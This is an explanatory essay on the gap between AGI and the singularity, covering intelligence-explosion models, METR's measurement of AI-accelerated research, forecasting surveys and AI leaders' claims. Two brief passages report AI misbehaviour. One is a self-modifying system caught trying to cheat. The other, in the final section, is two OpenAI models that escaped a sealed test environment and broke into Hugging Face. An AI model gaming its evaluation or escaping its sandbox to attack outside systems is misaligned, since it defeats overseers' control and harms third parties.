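| 5 | 4.9 years | 2.5 years | 2.0 years |
| 10 | 27 years | 5 years | 3.1 years |
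| 20 | 548 years | 10 years | 4.1 years |

Research gets harder in all three columns. An intelligence explosion requires the difficulty of research to grow more slowly than the workforce, which happens when r is above 1. So, contrary to what people often say, the fact that ideas are getting harder to find doesn't rule out an explosion.

The cases are also hard to tell apart at first. Two doublings take about eleven months if r is 1.2 and about fourteen if r is 0.7, and no existing measure of AI capability can reliably detect a difference like that.

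### Forethought's three loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes how AI could improve AI by writing better software, designing better chips, or (with robots) building more chip factories. The paper estimates the chance that each of these feedback loops would be strong enough to keep progress accelerating once AI runs all of it.

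| Loop | Main delay | Chance alone | Chance with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months to get new designs into production | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 90% |

These chances don't account for regulation, war or other human interference, so the real chances are lower. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over the loops in this order, with the one most likely to run away starting last, because software work is entirely virtual while factories need advanced robots.

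For software, they cite an estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At the bottom of the range, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last. At the top, if the first doubling takes six months, the formula reaches infinity in about fifteen months. The central estimate is above 1, which implies acceleration, but the range is too wide to support much confidence in it.

In the example with r at 1.2, the seventh doubling takes three months, as long as it takes to train a model. After that, training time would slow the loop unless AI found a way to shorten it. The loop wouldn't stop, because improvements made after a model's main training take much less time, but it would no longer follow the formula. Davidson and colleagues also think software progress could multiply the effective computing power behind AI by about ten trillion before reaching physical limits. That is roughly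 43 doublings, or four jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

They add that AI progress could become much faster without continuing to accelerate. Replacing human researchers would speed up progress at first, whatever the value of r, but with a weak feedback loop, progress would then slow again. Several years of progress could still happen in one year before that slowdown, and a school system that needs ten years to absorb a change would struggle to adapt.

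### Why the loop might stall

Toby Walsh, the computer scientist who wrote *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, sees no reason machines can't reach human-level intelligence, but he doubts that a singularity would follow. He argues, as Vinge did with his example of a fast-thinking dog, that speed alone isn't enough. He also distinguishes between being good at a task and being good at improving one's ability to do it. People have been intelligent for a very long time but have barely improved their own brains.

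That distinction is sound, but AI software is much easier to edit than a brain, and AI systems now do a good deal of the work of improving AI. Walsh's point that each generation of machines may improve by less than the one before holds up better.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar argument at greater length. He thinks advocates need unusually strong evidence because they predict that accelerating growth will continue through many doublings, which is rare. One of his examples is computer chips, where doubling density every two years now takes about eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

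The same example can support the other side. Density doubled about twenty times over those four decades, while the workforce grew eighteenfold, which is just over four doublings. That is nearly five doublings of output for each doubling of input, and Davidson and colleagues give about the same figure for computing power per dollar. So r was far above 1 even though ideas about chips became much harder to find.

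A better objection, from Thorstad, is that computing power isn't intelligence. In chess and weather forecasting, for example, exponential increases in computing power have brought only steady gains in performance. If a machine with ten times the effective computing power is only slightly better at research, doubling the number of chips or the efficiency of the algorithms doesn't double the AI workforce, and a high r for chips is weak evidence about the loop as a whole.

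Economists tend to worry about bottlenecks. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2017 that the essential tasks that are hardest to improve hold back growth, however fast everything else becomes. For example, a research project might take ten months, nine for thinking and programming and one for running experiments. If AI made the thinking and programming a thousand times faster, the project would still take just over a month. Even infinitely fast AI would make the project only ten times faster. In the same economists' models, growth can become explosive if machines take over every task, so the dispute is about whether some essential task will remain unautomated.

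The most likely bottleneck in AI research is computing power for experiments, but other fields have many more bottlenecks. A drug trial has to wait for patients to get better or worse, a power station takes years to build, and planning authorities hold hearings. Bottlenecks are therefore a stronger argument against runaway change in technology as a whole than against runaway progress in AI software. A company could have a superintelligence in its data centre for some time while hospitals and railways changed at an ordinary speed.

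### What METR found at Anthropic

Until 2026, the argument had to rely mostly on historical data about human researchers. That autumn METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic trying to measure whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. The estimate is relative to Anthropic's own pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

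| What METR estimated | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Growth in Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models didn't cause the current acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, although other factors probably played a part in late 2025. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

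Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The published scores also come from well-specified tasks, and the models are nearing the maximum score on many of the benchmarks.

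A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers, as Cotra (2026) worked out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. Since compute growth didn't speed up, algorithms had to improve perhaps two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers speed up, their speed-up has to be the square of the result, or four to nine times.
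3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, which raises her rough estimate to ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve times. Cotra finds this alarming because a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds leads to superintelligence within a year. But a sceptic could point out from the same figures that ten times as much research labour produced only twice as much progress, and that the loop can run away only if better models keep multiplying the labour enough to offset this low return.

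It is also possible that Anthropic was catching up. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a public index of AI capabilities. The best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning models" appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Reasoning models learn through trial and reward to work through a problem before answering. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that the 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's and that Anthropic's came a year later. Each company's pace roughly doubled once, and progress was roughly linear before and after. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from the new training method later.

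METR's lower figure for all developers fits this explanation, although METR suggests others, such as that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. The evidence that Anthropic sped up is good, but the evidence that AI caused most of the speed-up is weaker because it rests on METR's judgment of documents that the public can't see. A pace that doubles once and stays there is a jump, as you would expect from the initial speed-up that Davidson and colleagues describe. To show that the loop is running away, someone would have to find the pace increasing again, and then again more quickly.

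### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November. In it, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, proposed a different kind of measurement, which tracks how well a company's models predict text they have never seen. He argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate a language model's "loss". You show the model the start of a text and take the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word or word fragment that actually came next. The loss is the average over a large sample, and lower is better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to typical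 probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct continuation.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted lines to the loss scores on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

The bend may have a fairly ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the LessWrong forum, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem in about March 2026 and applied two years of human research at once. If so, the slow years are a misleading baseline. Averaged over the whole period since GPT-3.5, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 is roughly 0.06 a year, and the recent rate is about two and a half times that instead of seven times.

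The measure also has problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. He also observes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Those models differ enormously in capability because OpenAI made most of its progress in later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's falling loss curve in December and made the same point, that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. So loss can stay flat while capability rises quickly, and a sudden fall in loss doesn't establish that capability has accelerated by the same amount.

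None of this identifies a cause, and even a real sevenfold acceleration would be evidence for the loop only if AI had caused it. Pachocki's post says AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in this kind of training as soon as 2027, which suggests that OpenAI doesn't think this has happened yet.

### Is the loop strong enough?

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam tried to measure the loop's strength directly. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, concludes that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, "let alone run away". That puts its present strength at 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is enough to sustain it. The break-even value of r is also 1, and Forethought's lowest estimate of r is 0.4, at least twice Naam's figure, although the two models may not measure quite the same thing.

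*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) lists Naam's main reasons for doubting runaway acceleration: AI could automate only short pieces of the research process, each gain in capability should produce less of a speed-up than the last, and faster progress would need exponentially more money and computing power. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating. He wrote that in September, and METR's findings six weeks later count strongly against it. They don't refute his other reasons, since progress can speed up for a while even if the feedback loop is too weak to sustain the acceleration.

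In November the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion in "Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?" By Smith's account, they accept that progress has accelerated but show that each unit requires more research spending than the last. They also estimate an economic model of self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

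Rising difficulty is weaker evidence against runaway acceleration than it looks. In the worked example with r at 1.2, each doubling takes 78% more work than the one before, and the loop still runs away. The outcome depends on whether the work required grows faster than AI's capacity to do it. Garicano and Imas's model is stronger evidence if it shows that the difficulty is growing faster than the workforce.

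The other side expects the workforce to grow enormously. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* points out that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI. Since AI systems can be copied, automating those workers' jobs could add the equivalent of millions more. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI improved very suddenly. In both fields, he says, researchers can check the answers and let models practise thousands of times.

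The comparison works well for small experiments but less well for ideas that succeed in a small model and fail in a large one. The only sure way to check those ideas is a long, expensive training run, and a million extra researchers would all be waiting for the same computers.

Tom Davidson, who led Forethought's work on the three loops, has weighed METR's findings against this worry. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into stages:

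- **Better models provide more research labour.** This stage is much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate improvement in the models led to a large increase in labour.
- **More labour produces more research.** Progress has already doubled without computing power holding it back, which rules out the most pessimistic bottleneck theories. A shortage of computing power could still slow things down later.
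- **More research produces better models.** He thinks this stage is a little stronger than he had believed.

Davidson now expects AI to take over AI research considerably sooner than he did before, but he is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow, and says it "could go either way". This seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence so far. So news about how quickly AI is improving can lead someone to expect AGI sooner without much changing their forecast for runaway acceleration. Davidson warns that even without an explosion, automating AI research would probably make progress two to three times faster, and he doesn't think society could handle that either.

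### Starting the loop without AGI

The software loop needs only AI that can do the research and engineering at an AI company, so a system too narrow to count as AGI could start it.

Companies are automating AI research and development first, partly because they have all the data they need about how their own staff do it. GovAI reports that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. But according to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

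AGI could also be unable to run the loop that Davidson and colleagues think is most likely to accelerate. That loop needs chip factories, which need robots that can mine, build and repair. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left physical skills out of their test for AGI, so a machine could score 100% without being able to do any of that work.

So AGI is not required for every version of the loop, and it is not always enough. If a specialised research system started an intelligence explosion, it would probably soon produce machines with the broad abilities it lacked, and AGI would then be a result of the acceleration instead of its cause.

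## What goes wrong when forecasts merge the two?

Anyone who thinks that AGI and the singularity could arrive years apart needs a date for each. Ray Kurzweil has had two for decades: 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer*, his 2024 sequel, kept both. According to Orf (2026), in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, a column whose title gives people nineteen years to reach the singularity, the 2029 date goes back to 1999. Kurzweil argued then that AGI would arrive once computers could perform a trillion operations a second. (Graphics cards for video games reached that speed in about 2008, so the hardware clearly wasn't enough by itself.)

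Kurzweil expects people to spend the sixteen years in between merging with their machines. In the 2030s, tiny robots in the bloodstream would connect people's brains to remote computers, and people would think partly with those computers. In his 2005 book, he estimated that by the early 2030s, the computing power the world added each year would roughly match the brainpower of everyone alive. He didn't count that as the singularity because it would not yet have expanded human intelligence enough. He chose 2045 because he expected the computing power added that year to be about a billion times all human intelligence. A billionfold increase is about thirty doublings, so the amount added each year would have to double every five or six months.

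His gap is therefore the time steady exponential growth takes to reach a very large number. Someone who expects AI to sharply speed up its own development would predict a much shorter gap, and someone who expects progress to level off after AGI would give no second date.

Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, and he gave no separate date for a machine that only matched people. Kurzweil's date of 2045 was for a transformation that he expected long after machines had caught up with people. The two men may therefore hardly disagree about when machines will overtake us, even though Vinge's 2030 and Kurzweil's 2045 look fifteen years apart in a list of "singularity predictions".

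### What experts expected after human-level AI

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts about the gap directly, sending a questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 and receiving 170 replies. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They avoided the terms "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" because they thought these would associate the questionnaire with particular groups or opinions. The median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040.

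They then asked people to assume that HLMI existed and estimate the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty years.

| Who replied | Replies | Within 2 years (median) | Within 30 years (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 10% | 60% |
| People at two AGI conferences | 72 | 15% | 90% |
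| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 5% | 55% |
| The most-cited AI researchers | 29 | 5% | 50% |
| Everyone | 170 | 10% | 75% |

Few respondents expected a sudden jump. The overall estimate of a 75% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI was strongly influenced by attendees of the AGI conferences, who were the largest and most confident group. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) criticises the sample on these grounds. The most-cited researchers put the chance at 50%. Drawing a straight line between the two answers gives a median gap of about 19 years for the whole sample and 30 for the most-cited researchers. This method is crude, but both gaps are much too long to treat human-level AI and superintelligence as arriving on one date.

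According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), people who agree to predict when AGI will arrive almost certainly already think AGI is worth worrying about, and belief in the singularity was widespread in the AI community at the time. So that belief may have influenced the answers even though the questionnaire didn't use the word "singularity".

Müller and Bostrom asked how capable machines would become, but not how fast the world would change. The AI Impacts surveys, led by Katja Grace, asked about both. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers from the autumn of 2023. The researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, thirteen years earlier than the date in the 2022 survey.

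That looks close to the earlier 2040, but the two forecasts use different definitions of HLMI, a term researchers invented to avoid confusion. Grace and colleagues define it as unaided machines that can do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first survey in the series, notes that this is more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's definition.

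Between 280 and 300 people answered each of the follow-up questions about what would happen after HLMI:

| What happens | Within 2 years (median) | Within 30 years (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Global technological progress speeds up dramatically | 20% | 80% |
| AI becomes vastly better than humans | 10% | 60% |

The researchers thought dramatic acceleration was more likely than vastly superhuman AI over both periods. "Dramatically" and "vastly" are vague, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact difference.

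 But people who regarded the two as one event would have had no reason to give different answers.

Small changes in wording also moved the dates a long way. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every *occupation* instead of every *task*, the 50% date moved from 2047 to 2116, although they consider the two questions very similar. That sixty-nine-year difference is much larger than the sixteen years Kurzweil puts between AGI and the singularity, but researchers can measure the effect of wording by asking a question in two ways. If a question says "AGI or the singularity", nobody can tell afterwards which event each person had in mind.

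### The forecasts of 2026

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent forecasting records) a much more precise question than those older surveys had. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it arrives by then, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' date was 2047.

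The experts' halfway date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't moves the date to roughly 2057. The forecasts may also be too cautious. The experts predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability, but METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

The panel's experts also gave, on average, a 35% chance that AI's impact on society by 2040 would be at least comparable to that of agriculture, but their AGI answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison is rough because one figure is an average and the other comes from medians, but it suggests that many of them think AI could transform the world before it meets the panel's definition of AGI.

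Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI much sooner. In October 2026, their median dates were September 2027 for a "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for a "general" one. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) asked them to estimate the time between weak AGI and superintelligence. Their median was 28.1 months, down from 32.6 a year earlier.

The same website has two dates for "AGI", and superintelligence seems to arrive between them. Adding 28 months to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the date for general AI. This is partly because different people answered the questions and medians don't generally add up, and partly because the criteria for general AI include a robotics task, assembling a model car, which a superintelligence in a data centre might not be able to do.

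Metaculus also has a forecast for economic growth five years after AGI, with a median of 7.4% a year. That is more than twice today's rate but no faster than China managed for three decades. Only 35 people answered, so this is weak evidence. Still, the combined forecast is coherent, and a single date for "AGI/singularity" couldn't express it: AGI soon, superintelligence about two years later, and very fast but not runaway growth.

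The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, also uses separate milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the best human experts at virtually everything. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which followed METR's report on Anthropic, forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown, and gave a top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

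Precise definitions can show that forecasters disagree about the future and not only about terms. The Forecasting Research Institute requires AGI to beat the 90th percentile of professionals, which is a lower bar than beating the top experts. Yet its panel forecast that AI would meet the lower bar in 2050, while Lifland and colleagues gave roughly even odds that it would meet the higher one within fourteen months. The institute also requires the system to be commercially available and reasonably cheap, but those requirements could hardly explain a gap of two decades.

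### A median that nobody forecast

Suppose ten people agree with Kurzweil that AGI will arrive in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. If someone asks them, "When will AGI/the singularity happen?", each person has to guess which event the question is about.

| People who answer for AGI | People who answer for the singularity | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 2045 | 2040 |
| 5 | 5 | 2037 | 2037 |
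| 7 | 3 | 2029 | 2034 |

In the middle row, the median is 2037, but none of the forecasters expects anything in particular to happen that year. The answers also make it look as if the forecasters disagree by sixteen years, when they agree completely.

Comparing surveys over time makes this worse. If most people in an early survey took the question to be about the singularity, and most people in a later one took it to be about AGI, the median would fall from 2045 to 2029. A newspaper could report that experts had brought their forecasts forward by sixteen years, even though none of them had changed their mind.

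Dilmegani's *AGI/Singularity*, a compilation that the research firm AIMultiple updated in November 2026, risks confusing the two. He introduces his main graph as showing "the anticipated year of the singularity", but most of the forecasts behind it are for AGI or something similar. He describes the singularity as "also called Artificial General Intelligence", and elsewhere as an event that will bring a rapid increase in machine intelligence. His list of individual AGI predictions gives Kurzweil's as 2045, which is Kurzweil's date for the singularity, instead of 2029, Kurzweil's date for AGI.

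He also writes that 550 people answered Müller and Bostrom's question, "When is AGI likely to happen?" In fact, about 550 people received the questionnaire, 170 replied, and Müller and Bostrom deliberately did not ask about AGI. The other surveys in the compilation use different thresholds, such as 90% of economically relevant tasks or 99% of paid tasks.

Dilmegani keeps surveys, individual predictions and prediction markets apart, and calculates a weighted average for each year. This limits the effect of a wrong date only where many forecasts are averaged. With equal weights, correcting Kurzweil's date would move the average of all eighteen individual forecasts by less than a year, but it would move the average for a year with only two forecasts by eight years.

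He is probably right that forecasts have become earlier, because the AI Impacts surveys found the same thing with nearly identical questions. But the pooled graph can't show how much earlier they have become.

Headlines can leave out even more. The January article *Humanity May Achieve the Singularity Within the Next 3 Months, Scientists Suggest* (2026) reports on an analysis of fifteen years of surveys. The predictions it mentions for the singularity or AGI span almost half a century, and some experts expect it never to happen. The headline uses only the earliest end of that range and presents it as a date for the singularity.

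### Dating the singularity from translation

In 2022 the translation company Translated announced that it had measured how fast AI was approaching the singularity. It had recorded how long professional translators took per word to check and correct machine translations. The Next Web (2023) reported that the average had fallen from about 3.5 seconds in 2015 to 2 seconds, and would reach 1 second in around five years. Translators need about 1 second per word to check a colleague's work that requires no changes.

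Editing time is quite a good measure of translation quality because it reflects how much thought a correction takes, which can be a lot even when only one letter changes. Automatic scores often count how many characters an editor changed instead. Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* describes data from more than 2 billion edits by 136,000 freelancers.

The sample was narrower than the announcement suggests, though. It covered translation into six western European languages, all with plenty of training data. Translated left out sentences that took more than ten seconds per word to edit and those the machine had translated well enough to need no edits.

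Getting from there to the singularity takes several steps:

1. Editors will soon check machine translations as quickly as they check human ones.
2. So machines will translate as well as top professionals.
3. Many AI researchers, according to Translated, think that solving translation is the closest thing to producing AGI.
4. So AGI is near.
5. So the singularity is near.

The second step is reasonable for those six languages. The fourth doesn't follow from the third, because the closest thing to AGI can still be far from AGI. A system could match the best translators in 2027 without being able to run a laboratory or plan a holiday. The fifth step equates the singularity with AGI.

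Translated defined the "point of singularity" on its graph as the point at which checking a machine translation took no longer than checking a human one. But MultiLingual's *Translated Measured the Speed to Singularity in AI Using Trends in MT* (2022), which carried the company's announcement, explained the singularity as the point at which AI will equal human intelligence. PC Gamer's *Machine translation startup predicts humanity's impending obsolescence* then presented a forecast about editing as one about the human race, although Translated had written on its own page that machines "won't ever replace humans".

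The data fit the acceleration definition even less well. Editing time fell steadily, by about 0.2 seconds a year. Translated's explanation was that each further unit of progress needed exponentially more resources, which the industry kept supplying. The trend can't continue for long, since editing time would reach zero in about 2032, and translators need some time to read each sentence.

MultiLingual's *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance* described the same trend without making that leap. It reported that machine translation would probably be about as good as high-performing translators within about six years. That forecast is clear enough for anyone to check.

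### What a forecaster needs to know

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six events people might be predicting when they talk about AI "timelines". They include the arrival of a system with particular capabilities, an impact on the physical world, AI taking over AI research, and the point after which human decisions no longer make a practical difference. A good forecasting question has to specify one of these and how to tell that it has happened.

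The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks. The system can cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and it is compared with how well people performed in 2025. The definition's weak point is the judging, because AGI counts as having arrived when more than half the panel agree that it has. Metaculus uses practical tests instead. Manifold, another forecasting site, has a copy of the Metaculus question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, whose tests include a two-hour conversation in which judges try to identify the machine.

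A question about acceleration needs a measure of change. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of a 2022 forecasting tournament, includes one measure, a year in which world output is more than 15% above the highest of any earlier year. At that rate, the economy would double in about five years. Because the comparison is with the highest earlier year, a rebound from a slump doesn't count. The forecasters gave such a year a 3.8% chance by 2070. A forecaster interested in courts or schools would need a different measure.

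With these definitions, someone could ask:

1. What is the chance that AGI will arrive by 2050?
2. If it does, what is the chance that superintelligence will follow within two years, or within thirty?
3. If it does, what is the chance that world output will grow by 15% in some year before 2050?
4. If it doesn't, what is the chance of such a year anyway?

People often leave out the last question, but it matters because the acceleration could happen without AGI. If a forecaster answers 60% to the first question, 30% to the third and 5% to the fourth, the chance of a 15% year is 20% (18% with AGI plus 2% without it). If asked for the chance of "AGI/singularity" by 2050, the same forecaster could truthfully answer either 60% or 20%.

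## What did company leaders mean when they said AGI or the singularity had arrived?

Between June 2025 and September 2026, several leaders of AI companies said that the singularity or AGI was close, had begun or had arrived. Unlike respondents to forecasting surveys, they didn't have to use someone else's definition, and most didn't offer their own. Their other remarks show what they probably meant.

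### Altman's gentle singularity

In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in his blog essay *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In the next sentence he said that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence", so by his own account superintelligence hadn't arrived. He also called ChatGPT more powerful, in some big sense, than any human who has ever lived, but his reason was that hundreds of millions of people rely on it every day, which shows its influence rather than its intelligence.

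The essay doesn't fit the acceleration definition either, because that definition requires change to become too fast for people to keep up. Altman expected technological progress to keep accelerating, and thought AI might let researchers do a decade's work in a year or even a month. But he wrote that people are "capable of adapting to almost anything", and gave the job changes after the Industrial Revolution as an example. His meaning is closest to Kurzweil's, in which technology transforms human life and people keep up by merging with it. Altman wrote that "the merge happens slowly".

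His use of "event horizon" is less clear. If he meant Vinge's prediction horizon, he still made predictions beyond it, including AI systems with novel insights in 2026, useful robots in 2027, and people still swimming in lakes in the 2030s. He may have meant only that there was no going back. That reading suits the word "gentle", since an astronaut crossing the event horizon of a very large black hole would notice nothing special.

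However, Altman also described progress as a smooth exponential curve that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". An exponential curve looks this way from every point, because it grows by the same factor each year. Something that doubles annually does so in 1990 just as it does in 2040. The curve is therefore no evidence that anyone crossed a horizon in 2025.

Altman's better evidence was that people were using AI to do AI research. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and said it was not the same as an AI updating its own code with complete autonomy. Kahn (2025), a journalist at Fortune, thought Altman might be right about the event horizon, citing the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system that modifies its own code. But its developers had also caught it trying to cheat, which made Kahn less sure that the singularity would be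 "gentle".

### Musk's singularity before AGI

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, said on the *Moonshots* podcast in January 2026 that "we have entered the technological singularity". LaPresse (2026) reports that he called it "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon", and summarises his meaning as the irreversible moment when AI accelerates exponentially and surpasses human intelligence, which combines parts of both definitions.

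Later that month, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Musk said there might be AI "smarter than any human by the end of this year", and by the end of 2027 at the latest. The Star's *Elon Musk says 'singularity' is here* (2026) describes the singularity as the moment when AI becomes smarter than any human. If Musk meant the same thing, he was predicting something that, a few weeks earlier, he had said was already here.

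According to Electrek (2026), he predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 when it didn't. So in January he seems to have thought that the singularity had started but AGI was still to come. This makes sense only if "the singularity" means a period of rapid change that leads up to AGI, which isn't how most people use the term.

At the end of January, Musk described Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as "Just the very early stages of the singularity". The agents were discussing how to automate Android phones, and one was complaining about its human. Fortune (2026) also quotes Musk's next sentence, that we use "much less than a billionth of the power of our Sun", but neither definition of the singularity involves energy. He also understated the gap, since people use roughly 20 trillion watts, about one part in 19 trillion of the Sun's output. At 2% growth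 a year, reaching a billionth would take about 500 years.

By the summer he had a simpler argument: "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." The first sentence is true, but the capability definition requires a machine to be better than people overall, not just at many things.

### Hassabis changes his definition

Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, disagreed with Musk at first. *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (Stellar Moments, 2026), which summarizes his January interview with Bloomberg, reports that he called Musk's claim "very premature". According to *Demis Hassabis said this might be the 'foothills of the singularity.' What?* (Bonifield, 2026), he had also told Bloomberg that the singularity was "another word for a full AGI arriving", which plainly treats the two as the same event. Under that definition, Hassabis had to reject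 Musk's claim, because he put the chance of AGI by 2030 at only 50%.

In May, Hassabis closed the main presentation at Google I/O, the company's developer conference, by saying that humanity was in "the foothills of the singularity". He chose the phrase deliberately, telling Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, that he and his colleagues had "debated it back and forth". He added that, to him, the word "means the era that we're in".

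He explained himself more fully at Stanford the same week. He described AGI as "the technology" and the singularity as the era "in and around when the advent of AGI happens" (McDowell, 2026), so he no longer treated them as one thing. He still expected AGI in 2030, give or take a year, and told Axios that it could arrive in four years or sooner (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026).

In four months, Hassabis went from "very premature" to "foothills", although his date for AGI had hardly moved. The two remarks are consistent, since "foothills" implies that the main event is still ahead. He also had new evidence, because AI agents had become useful in people's work that year. But part of the change came from the definition of the singularity. If it means the era around AGI's arrival, rather than the arrival itself, it can start before AGI exists.

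Of these leaders, Hassabis came closest to the acceleration definition. He told the Stanford audience that AGI would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and take a decade instead of a century. He also said that government regulation was falling behind, and that any AI rules written two years earlier would be "ancient history now". He thought a faster and more flexible kind of regulation could work, so he was warning that institutions might fail to adapt, not claiming that they can't.

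He also complained that economists were sceptical and kept asking where AI was showing up in GDP. That seems a fair question to ask someone who compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, though on his timetable most of the effect would come after 2030.

### "We are now, like, in the singularity"

Altman returned to the subject on the *Relentless* podcast, released on 25 July 2026. "We are now, like, in the singularity", he said, adding that he had been waiting for it his whole life. The published extracts don't include a definition of the term, so journalists offered several of their own.

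ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) described the singularity as the threshold at which AI can improve itself. In Fortune, Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026) described it as AI surpassing humans. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) described it as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. Readers could easily take a different claim from each article, and only Fortune's description comes close to AGI.

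Many reports linked the remark to a security breach that OpenAI had disclosed a few days earlier. During an internal test of hacking ability, two of its models escaped their sealed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. They were looking for material that would help them complete the test. Brian Jackson, a technology analyst, told Fortune that the models hadn't set their own goals or learned to sustain themselves, and that OpenAI could still shut them down.

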